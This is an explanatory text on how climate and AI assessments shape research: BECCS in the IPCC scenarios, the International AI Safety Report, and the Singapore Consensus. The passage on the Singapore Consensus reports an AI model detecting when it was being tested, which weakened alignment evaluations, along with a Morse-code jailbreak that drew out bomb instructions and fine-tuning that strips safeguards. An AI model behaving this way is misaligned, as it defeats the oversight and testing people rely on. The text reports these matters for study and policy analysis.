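At a 5 per cent discount rate, the model would include only cuts that cost less than $16 a tonne today and leave the remaining emissions to be offset later. It also typically assumes perfect knowledge of future technology, so it includes no extra cuts now in case removal fails. Because BECCS produces energy, a high carbon price makes it look even cheaper. Discounting only partly explains the reliance on removal. Some emissions are very hard to eliminate, and studies available in 2016 suggested that no pathway gave an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C without substantial removal.

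### How one pathway entered the shared set

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how BECCS reached the scenarios that climate researchers share. The IPCC's scenarios from 2000 started with stories about how societies might develop and assumed no climate policy. In 2006 the panel decided to stop writing scenarios and ask modellers for them instead, partly so that it would not be assessing its own work. Each new pathway started from an end point, the amount of extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre, and modellers worked out how the world might get there.

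At a meeting in 2007, experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre for the lowest pathway. Both required steep cuts in emissions, but the lower one also used large areas of land to grow fuel crops for BECCS. Only one modelling group had produced a pathway that low, and even that group doubted it was feasible, so it was hardly representative of the literature. Some of the scientists present, including Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare, argued that leaving it out would be a political choice, since governments would then never see that future assessed.

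The IPCC had a committee check the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations, and other modelling teams tried to reproduce it. All four replications reached 2.6 watts and relied on BECCS. The committee recommended including the pathway but warned that it depended on assumptions about technology and institutions that would be "very challenging to achieve".

The replications showed that the calculations were sound, but they could not show that anyone could build the technology on that scale. All four teams assumed that someone could, and this was the assumption most likely to be wrong. Still, Meinshausen and Hare had a point, because a set of scenarios without the lower pathway would also have steered research, by suggesting that the 2 °C limit was already out of reach.

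### Whether the assessment made BECCS look normal

By the time of the Paris Agreement, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) had moved from an exploratory model run to a standard part of climate scenarios. Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios from the IPCC's 2014 assessment that gave a likely chance of staying below 2 °C. In many of them, the carbon dioxide removed was about equal to the whole remaining carbon budget. The models typically assumed that fuel crops would cover one to two times the area of India. Some included large-scale BECCS as early as 2030, although there was only one large demonstration plant in 2016.

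Modellers usually published net emissions, which subtract removals from what people emit, so readers could not easily see how large the removals were. Anderson and Peters called relying on removals "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor and vulnerable people would suffer most if removal failed. They supported research on it but wanted governments to plan their emission cuts as if it would not work at scale.

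Beck and Mahony put more of the responsibility on the IPCC, which they say "performed an important legitimating function" for BECCS. Once an official pathway showed that the world could still meet the 2 °C limit, negotiators treated the limit as achievable, and governments began to discuss removal as an option. Policymakers also influenced the modelling, since the European Union had been asking modellers about very low emissions before the panel chose the pathway. Their account establishes that BECCS gained official standing, but it cannot show how much more governments would have cut emissions if it had not.

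Klaus Lackner, who develops ways to capture carbon dioxide from the air, and several colleagues challenged this part of the argument in a letter to *Science*, reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They wrote that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that faith in removal had delayed other action. They argued that countries had failed to cut emissions because each hoped to benefit from the others' efforts, and that giving up a possible remedy would not change that. Anderson and Peters answered that 2 °C scenarios without BECCS burn considerably less fossil fuel. That is what happens in a model when removal is excluded, which is different from what a government would do. Governments were already missing climate targets before BECCS was included in the scenarios, so Lackner and his colleagues have the stronger argument on this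 point.

Modellers had studied the problem themselves. *Biophysical and economic limits to negative CO2 emissions* (Smith, Davis and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much land, water, energy and money different removal methods would need. Several leading modellers, including Rogelj and Detlef van Vuuren, co-wrote it, and Anderson and Peters cited it to support their objections. Beck and Mahony accept that modellers knew their models' weaknesses and tried to explain them, but think the warnings got lost as results passed from modellers to users. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group on physical science for the next assessment, conceded that the 2014 report had included removal "not in a fully transparent way".

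The 2018 report was more open about carbon removal. Its summary for policymakers set out four example routes to 1.5 °C and charted removals separately from emissions. One route used no bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), while another used it to remove 1,191 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The route without BECCS assumed that people would use much less energy and relied on forests and other land to absorb carbon. It came from a study published in 2018, so the rush of research after the Paris Agreement produced an alternative to BECCS as well as more scenarios that relied on it.

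### Telling influence from growth

Climate research was growing rapidly regardless of new IPCC reports. Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx (2016), in *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics*, counted 222,060 papers published between 1980 and 2014, with the total doubling every five to six years. At that pace, a topic's annual output would rise by 41 to 52 per cent in three years just by keeping up with the field. As with the NIH grants, before-and-after counts must be adjusted for this growth.

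The size of the field also depends on how researchers define it. Fu and Waltman (2021) analysed about 120,000 publications from 2001 to 2018, far fewer than Haunschild and colleagues found, even though most of the papers in the larger collection must also date from after 2000. A topic might therefore seem to grow faster than climate research under one definition and more slowly under the other. Khojasteh et al. (2024) attribute the large body of scholarship to the IPCC's reports and the general increase in research, which may be right but doesn't separate the two causes.

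In *Exploring the impact of the IPCC Assessment Reports on science*, Vasileiadou, Heimeriks and Petersen (2011) counted citations of the first four assessments in scientific papers and found that the impact grew with each one, independently of the growth of climate research. Most of the citing papers came from the geophysical sciences and from Western countries, though both imbalances were shrinking. However, the citations seemed fairly generic. A researcher who cites the IPCC in an opening sentence to say that the climate is warming might have done the same study without it. The citations are therefore good evidence of the reports' authority, but weaker evidence that the reports changed what researchers studied.

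Publication dates are a sharper test. Arthur Petersen, who co-wrote the citation study, reviews the wider evidence in *Disciplines* (2022), another chapter of the Cambridge book. He reports that the number of papers based on integrated assessment models rises sharply before each round of IPCC reports. Steady growth in the field would not produce repeated surges before the panel's deadlines, so the reports very probably affect when modellers publish. They may have less effect on what modellers study. If modellers only hurried to finish papers they were already writing, output should dip after each deadline, whereas extra research would raise the total over the whole cycle.

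Petersen also describes how the panel affects the content of research. Some IPCC authors point out a gap in the literature and then do the missing research themselves. Being a lead author helps researchers publish, and their publications help them gain influence in the IPCC. The panel's needs have also been the main reason for projects that compare climate models, and funding for studies of past climates grew as those studies became more prominent in its reports. Each of these could create a loop in which an assessment favours one kind of research, funders and researchers respond, and the next assessment finds more of it to review.

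### What the shared scenarios left out

Anderson and Peters noted in 2016 that very few scenarios explored how to stay below 2 °C without removing carbon. Beck and Mahony cite studies arguing that scenarios driven mainly by a carbon price neglected changes in behaviour and in how societies are organised. Because such changes are hard to price, one would expect a cost-minimising model to neglect them.

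The literature the IPCC reviewed was similarly skewed. *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (Bjurström and Polk, 2011) examined the sources of the 2001 assessment and found a strong bias towards natural science and economics. According to Petersen, the panel's influence in the 1990s helped direct funding towards uncertainties in the physical science, with little going to uncertainties about how people would act. He also cites the geographer Mike Hulme's view that researchers left some important questions unstudied because of the IPCC's central role.

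This shows which subjects received little attention, but not that the scenarios took money or people away from them. Universities and funders had favoured natural science and economics for their own reasons, and sociologists had not always wanted to study climate change. The best evidence of crowding out would be researchers who had planned to study, say, changes in diet or travel, but switched to BECCS because the next report needed it. The interviews with IPCC authors come close to this for the 1.5 °C report. They show that scientists changed their plans, but not which projects they dropped.

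The highest of the shared pathways, which reaches a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, has caused a similar dispute. Many studies used it to represent a future without climate policy, and critics objected that it required an implausible expansion of coal. Modellers found it useful because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But a reader who took it for a forecast would have overestimated the likely damage.

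The scenarios designed in 2025 and 2026 for the next round of climate-model runs address both disputes. Their designers judged emissions as high as those in the old top pathway implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper and climate policy had spread, so they chose a lower top pathway. At the low end, they separated rapid cuts from later removal. In one scenario, emissions fall about as quickly as the designers considered plausible. In another, emissions fall more slowly, the temperature rises further, and large net removals then bring it back down. Researchers can now compare the damage along the two routes, including any that remains after the temperature falls.

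## The International AI Safety Report

Like the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, the first international assessment report on AI began with a request from governments at a summit. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. The British government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, to lead it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments have much less control over its text than they do over IPCC reports, since they nominate advisers but the chair decides what to print.

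### Editions and rules

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the advisory panel | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Delhi |

The interim edition was *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), kept the same basic structure, with chapters on what the technology can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions.

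The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which give the chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The UN and each country that attended the Bletchley summit could nominate one member each to the advisory panel. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report must not make policy recommendations, and it must state where experts agree and "where and why there is disagreement".

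Under these rules, no single government could have deleted the graphs that Saudi Arabia kept out of the IPCC's Berlin summary. But a great deal depends on one person, who also picks the writers and so can tilt the conclusions, just as the organisers of a medical panel can.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the next edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (UK government, 2025), a web page about the first full edition, officials wrote that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content, and that the chair and writers had considered all the feedback, including industry's, and used it where needed. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control over the text. British officials also work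 in the secretariat, which coordinates edits after the panel has commented and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, but the procedure can't guarantee the independence the officials claimed.

According to a disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government. In Gilbert's terms, the contributors let it stand as the group's position without each having to believe it. Their own views differ widely. The senior advisers that year included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of names which contributors believe a given claim.

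### One page of differing views

The main text of the interim edition ends with a page headed "Differing views", which has two entries, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He thought the general tone "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He called the absence of human-rights assessments done before a system is built "a significant omission".

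Neither of the later editions lists such a page in its contents, although the rules would also allow a member's objection to appear in a footnote. An outsider can't tell whether the panel was content with the later drafts, the chair settled objections by changing the text, or members had objections and decided not to publish them. The 2026 edition's opening account of the process describes how the writers handle reviewers' feedback but does not mention the option of recording a differing view. Governments at the IPCC and the NIH panels rarely used such options either.

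Seoighe's objections had mixed results. The 2025 edition added a statement that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, which may have been a response to his complaint about tone. But it still did not discuss how regulation might affect the development of AI, and the 2026 edition left human rights to other assessments.

Under the rules, only panel members, whom governments nominate, have the right to a printed objection. The writers and senior advisers, some of whom have argued with one another in public for years, have no similar right. Their disagreements appear in the report only if the writers choose to describe them.

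### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The International AI Safety Report describes many disagreements. The table compares how the opening summaries of its three editions treat three disputed subjects. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate | Some experts consider it implausible within several years, some consider it likely, and some see a modest chance of something very severe | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |
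| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown by far the most likely, while others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely | Anything from slow to extremely rapid, with some experts supporting each possibility | Progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030 |
| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs and demand to offset losses, possibly completely | Many economists expect new jobs and demand to offset losses, partly or even completely | Some economists expect new jobs to offset losses, while others argue that employment and wages could fall significantly |

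The rules require the writers to explain why experts disagree, and they do so fairly well. According to Bengio's 2024 edition, people often disagree about the larger risks because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well that will work and how fast AI will advance. On the pace of progress, experts disagree about whether developers can overcome the remaining weaknesses with more data and computing power or will need new breakthroughs. Policymakers can use these explanations to see which future evidence would settle an argument.

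The International AI Safety Report says little about how many experts hold each view. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest chance of it. That would be accurate if, out of 100 experts, 5 thought it implausible, 5 thought it likely and 90 saw a modest chance. It would be equally accurate if the numbers were 45, 45 and 10, although the first group would be close to a consensus and the second deeply divided.

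The wording on jobs shows how this can confuse a reader who follows the series. In the first two summaries, "many" economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, and in the third it was "some". Economists may have changed their minds, or different writers may have chosen a different word. The writers can be more precise, as when the 2024 chapter on jobs described scenarios in which demand for human labour collapses as "relatively fringe" among economists.

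Readers also seldom learn who disagrees. In the 2024 chapter on loss of control, the writers stated that "some leading researchers" had emphasised such scenarios. They cited *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, whose first author is Bengio, the report's chair. Its other authors include Sören Mindermann, who coordinated the report's scientific work, and at least three of the report's senior advisers. In the same paragraph they also cited sceptics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, so the chapter is not one-sided. But a reader who did not look up the reference would not know that the chair was on one side of the dispute he was summarising.

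The 2026 summary describes possible outcomes for loss of control and the pace of progress, with reasons for each, instead of describing rival camps as before. For example, progress might slow because data or energy runs short, or accelerate because AI systems speed up AI research. The full text adds some numbers, including forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD. However, the new summary leaves out the disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 summary said that expert opinion on this "varies greatly", and the 2026 full text still does.

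A forecast of anything from slow to extremely rapid progress rules out almost nothing, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could all accept it. In that way it resembles lowest-common-denominator wording. Unlike with the river town's "at least 3 metres", however, readers can still see the equivalent of the 12-metre estimate. Bengio has defended this approach, arguing that governments and businesses should prepare for every plausible scenario. The IPCC's critics in 2007 had asked for much the same treatment of the ice sheets. But the phrase doesn't indicate how likely each case is, so it is of little use to an official who has to choose between preparations.

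The report's wording is more definite where researchers have run tests, and it has changed with the results. The 2024 report found no strong evidence that current AI could help people make biological weapons. The 2025 report described an experiment in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than human experts with internet access. By 2026 several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. On cyberattacks, the report at first found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks, but later described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The text might have been harder to revise this quickly if its authors had had to satisfy every government.

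### What the 2026 edition no longer covers

The 2025 edition had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has 8. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that the previous edition also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote omits two other subjects that lost their own sections, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies and the global AI divide, meaning the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China. They added one new section, on risks to human autonomy.

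The International AI Safety Report gives two reasons for limiting its scope. The first is that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, cover the wider effects of AI. The second is that the report would be most useful where there is the least scientific evidence, because policymakers there face what it calls an evidence dilemma. If governments act early, they may impose measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

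There is a case for the change. A group that needed unanimity would probably have kept all 13 subjects, whereas the chair has the authority to cut. But the 2026 edition leaves out some of the best-documented problems, including bias and privacy violations, which the 2025 edition listed among the well-established harms. The boundary is also hard to apply consistently, because the new edition still covers AI-generated scams and intimate images, which are equally well documented.

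The series has reversed its priorities on some of these subjects. In 2024 Bengio named the AI divide and the environment as topics he wanted the next edition to cover in more detail, and each had its own section in 2025. Neither had one in 2026, although that edition appeared just before a summit in India. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential.

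A report's scope can matter more to research than the wording of any finding, because grant applicants can cite a chapter on their subject. Researchers who work on subjects the International AI Safety Report omits will lose little if the UN panel covers those subjects thoroughly. Otherwise, the report will have helped to define AI safety in a way that excludes their work.

### The United States declines to sign

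*AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME newsletter, reported that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the 2026 edition. Bengio said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions. It is unclear whether the administration objected to the content. At the time, it was withdrawing from other international bodies, including the IPCC.

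Signing the report means less than signing a treaty, because a government takes part by nominating a member of the advisory panel and, according to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any government's views. In 2024 and 2025 the American nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel has nominees from the same countries as the year before except the United States, which leaves the 29 nations counted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities still helped to write the report, and American companies reviewed it.

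The report's rules allowed it to come out on schedule without American support, whereas one unwilling government can hold up an IPCC report, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows. Perrigo nonetheless wrote that the American withdrawal called into question the report's mission of giving governments a shared understanding of the risks. The withdrawal did little to weaken the 2026 edition as a review of the evidence, but it made the report less useful as a basis for international agreements, because many of the leading developers are American and their government has not accepted it as a starting point.

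### How quickly it goes out of date

Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models at programming and at abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. He advised readers to consider the new capabilities when reading the risk assessments.

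This experience helps to explain the shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, conceded that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication to keep pace. Even with the update, the next full edition aged quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

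The measure behind such statements comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying them to attempt the tasks. They run an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people need. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is stricter and therefore much shorter. "Reliably" in the 2026 edition probably refers to the 80 per cent horizon, since the October update had already put the 50 per cent horizon at over two hours.

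| When | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 update | 50 per cent horizon | Over 2 hours, up from 18 minutes a year before |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 50 per cent horizon | About 4.9 hours, with a margin from 2.7 to 10.4 |
| February 2026 edition | "Reliably" | About half an hour |
| METR's notice, May 2026 | 50 per cent horizon | Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |

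The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took it from METR's data file. In January 2026 it was the longest horizon METR had measured. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that their mid-January forecasts for 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later. METR added its notice about the 16-hour limit on 8 May, the same day as its estimate for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had pointed out in January that its tests contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not complete.

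METR had not logged another update to the page by October 2026, so there is no exact late-2026 figure to compare with the half hour. A rough comparison is possible because METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons follow very similar trends. The 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, and 16 hours is seven times as long. If the 80 per cent horizon grew in proportion, half an hour would have become about three and a half hours by May 2026. The true figure could be lower if the half hour was based on a newer model than GPT-5. It could be higher because 16 hours is only the point at which METR's tests stop being reliable, and models have continued to improve since May.

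These times are also easy to misread. The people METR timed were new to each project, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, unlike much of what programmers do at work.

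The International AI Safety Report appears yearly with updates in between, more often than the IPCC's full assessments, which come out every six or seven years. Some of the report's statements still become outdated sooner than others. Its list of reasons why experts disagree about future progress remains useful, but its statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control was about the systems of late 2025. Readers a year later need newer tests before they rely on that statement.

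### Effects on research

The report's leaders have wanted it to influence research from the start. The interim edition argued in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This comes close to a policy recommendation, which the report's rules forbid. The 2025 edition listed questions where, it said, researchers broadly agreed that progress would help. Every section of the 2026 edition listed gaps in the evidence to guide future research.

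The 2025 list of questions is very broad. It covers how fast AI will advance and how to measure that, what level of risk should trigger action, and how policymakers can get information from companies. It also covers how to assess risks, how models work internally, and how to make them behave reliably. Almost anyone in AI safety could find their own work on it, which may be why agreement was so widespread. The gaps listed in 2026 are tied to particular risks, so they should be more useful to a funder with a limited budget.

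The series has already prompted some new research. For the 2026 edition, the OECD developed scenarios of AI progress to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute worked with the writers on forecasts. The writers therefore helped produce some of the evidence they were reviewing, which is unusual for an assessment report. The IPCC stopped writing its own emissions scenarios partly to avoid reviewing its own work.

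The report's influence on funding would be harder to establish. The UK AI Security Institute hosts part of the secretariat and also pays for safety research, so it could fund a topic because the report covers it or because its staff already thought the topic important. The 2026 report dropped some subjects, including AI bias and privacy, and their funding could be compared with funding for the subjects it kept. If funding for both groups grew at similar rates before February 2026, and funding for the dropped subjects then fell behind while funding for the others grew, the change of scope would be a plausible cause.

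## The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities

The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence and lists research gaps along the way. A related document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), consists mostly of such a list. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff gathered to agree on what people working on AI safety should study. The organisers published it twelve days later. It is meant to shape the field's research agenda, so the main test of its success is whether researchers and funders have changed what they do.

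### How the draft became a consensus

A committee of eight wrote a draft before the meeting. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other sources, among them research agendas from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times in response to written and in-person comments.

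Song and colleagues describe the result as "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They don't define consensus, mention a vote or print any minority view, and they note that contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. A name on the list therefore shows that someone took part, but not that they endorsed every item. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) says on its web page of the same title (2025) that the participants met to "identify and demonstrate consensus". Those two aims can conflict, because organisers who want to demonstrate agreement have little reason to look for disagreement.

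The participants came from 11 countries, but the list gives their employers rather than their countries, so readers can't tell how many came from each. Of just over 100 individual contributors, 11 worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. MIT and Tsinghua had six each. The British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes sent staff, and seven contributors were officials from Singapore's digital ministry and two of its agencies. Nobody on the list worked for a large Chinese AI company or the US federal government.

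Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped lead both this project and the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.

### One problem from each area

The first of the three areas is risk assessment, which includes testing systems for dangerous abilities. Song and colleagues cite a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, a flaw that testers discovered only after its release. Testing can prove that a harmful ability exists, but it may miss one if testers ask in the wrong way, so researchers need better ways to draw out hidden abilities. The problem has since become harder because some systems can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, noticed this so often in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests could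 not give reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned.

The next area is developing trustworthy systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. In 2025, a few dozen steps of training on harmful data were often enough to undo the best protections. A year later, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge could withstand several hundred steps. Developers can do better by removing dangerous material from the data before they train the model. In one experiment, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological hazards as methods applied after training did.

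The remaining area, control, covers what people do once a system is in use. One problem is how to supervise an AI system more capable than its supervisors. A possible answer is a chain in which people oversee a weak system, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Researchers at MIT have proposed ways to measure how reliable such chains are. If a chain has three links and each independently works 90 per cent of the time, all three work only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The links may also fail together, since similar AI systems tend to make similar mistakes.

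### Research that rivals can share

Companies and governments compete over AI, so Song and colleagues mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain from sharing what they learn even with competitors. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety.

The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and Mindermann co-wrote. The paper covers four risks of working with a rival: the research may make AI more dangerous in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. One of its precedents is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental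 war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

| Area of research | Example | An obstacle to sharing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
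| Infrastructure | Shared computing power for safety experiments | A rival could use it to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model helps people to make biological or nuclear weapons | The tests can involve national security secrets | Harder |

This test favours research that checks claims, records good practice or warns others of a danger. Song and colleagues apply the label to thresholds for unacceptable risk and to the reporting of serious incidents. A single topic can also include some work that meets the test and some that does not. For example, a company may gain by warning others that a new system could help criminals, but it may not want to share its methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities.

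The test excludes much of the research on building trustworthy systems, because a method that makes AI more reliable usually makes it a better product too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both safety and performance. A company that discovers a similar method has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

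The ease with which rivals can cooperate on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of cooperation in different areas. A funder who relied on the label alone might pay for the easiest joint projects and leave harder problems to companies working in private. Song and colleagues cite the Bucknall paper when they suggest cooperating on certain risk evaluations, but the Consensus does not mention that the paper rates evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can share testing software without sharing the secrets that some tests require.

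### Whether the list ranks anything

The conference organisers' web page on the Consensus (SCAI, 2025) lists "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal. The 2025 text identifies areas much better than it prioritises them. It has 25 numbered topics, most of which contain several problems, but no ranking, cost estimates or suggestions for what to postpone if money is short. Song and colleagues say they tried to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions", and being inclusive usually makes priority lists longer.

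A second meeting, in May 2026, produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Members of the organising committee | 8 | 14 |
| Large Chinese technology companies among contributors' employers | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
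| Main areas | 3 | 4 |
| Numbered topics | 25 | 21 |

The fourth area is societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It had only a paragraph in the 2025 edition, and the new edition expanded it because incidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

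The 2026 edition also includes a guide to the "most urgent" research in seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. The guide lists about 35 research directions but does not rank them or the seven areas. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues welcome "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", but in the conclusion they acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if the contributors agree that every item deserves funding but disagree about which to fund first.

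Some remarks elsewhere in the 2026 edition would help a funder more than the list does, because they suggest where extra money would achieve more. For images of child sexual abuse, the edition describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standards and adoption, so another research grant might achieve less than persuading companies to use existing tools. It also says that research on AI's effects on society is greatly under-emphasised, and that it is unclear whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has practical advantages over simpler methods.

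The new edition also dropped its sections on the science of measurement and on making precise edits to a model. The main report no longer discusses corrigibility, which means designing a system so that it lets people correct it or shut it down, although the companion report covers the related problem of interrupting agents. Bengio and colleagues do not explain these changes, so a funder can't tell whether the contributors now consider the topics less important.

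### What the scope leaves out

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude research on AI policy. Song and colleagues call technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" and say that safety will also depend on how people study risks and put the solutions into practice. That explains why policy matters, but not why they excluded research on it. The 2026 edition says only that the Consensus is scientific and "not a policy document".

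This limit leaves out the question of whether anyone should build certain systems at all. The 2025 text comes closest to that question in a short section on avoiding dangerous capabilities, which describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is intelligent in one narrow field, while a robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control, so Song and colleagues propose research on systems that lack at least one. Developers could use that research to avoid building the most dangerous combination, but Song and colleagues do not discuss whether developers should be required to avoid it.

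Leaving the question out probably made agreement easier, since some contributors worked for companies trying to build such systems. Bengio and colleagues go slightly further in 2026, writing that a race between global powers to develop AI is not in the interest of any country's people. Miro Plueckebaum, who contributed to both editions, discussed speed outside the Consensus, in a September 2026 Business Times article whose title begins "Pacing AI development is possible".

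The 2025 edition said that experts had reached no consensus on how likely loss of control is, and gave this as a reason to study the subject. People who expect opposite answers can sincerely agree that a question is worth studying, so they can sign a list of research priorities more easily than a forecast.

The 2026 edition leaves out that statement and makes more predictions of its own. For example, it says that a major biological attack using AI assistance "may be possible within months or years". Readers can't tell how many contributors share that view, so the risk of hidden disagreement is greater than in the first edition.

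The 2026 conclusion also states that a lack of scientific progress may not be the main obstacle to managing risk, because developers could have prevented some recent incidents with methods they already had. This limits what readers should expect a research agenda to achieve.

### Programmes that fund the same topics

No funder appears to have said publicly that the Consensus led it to support a project, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on funding. Many programmes from 2025 and 2026 cover the same topics, but most have other likely origins.

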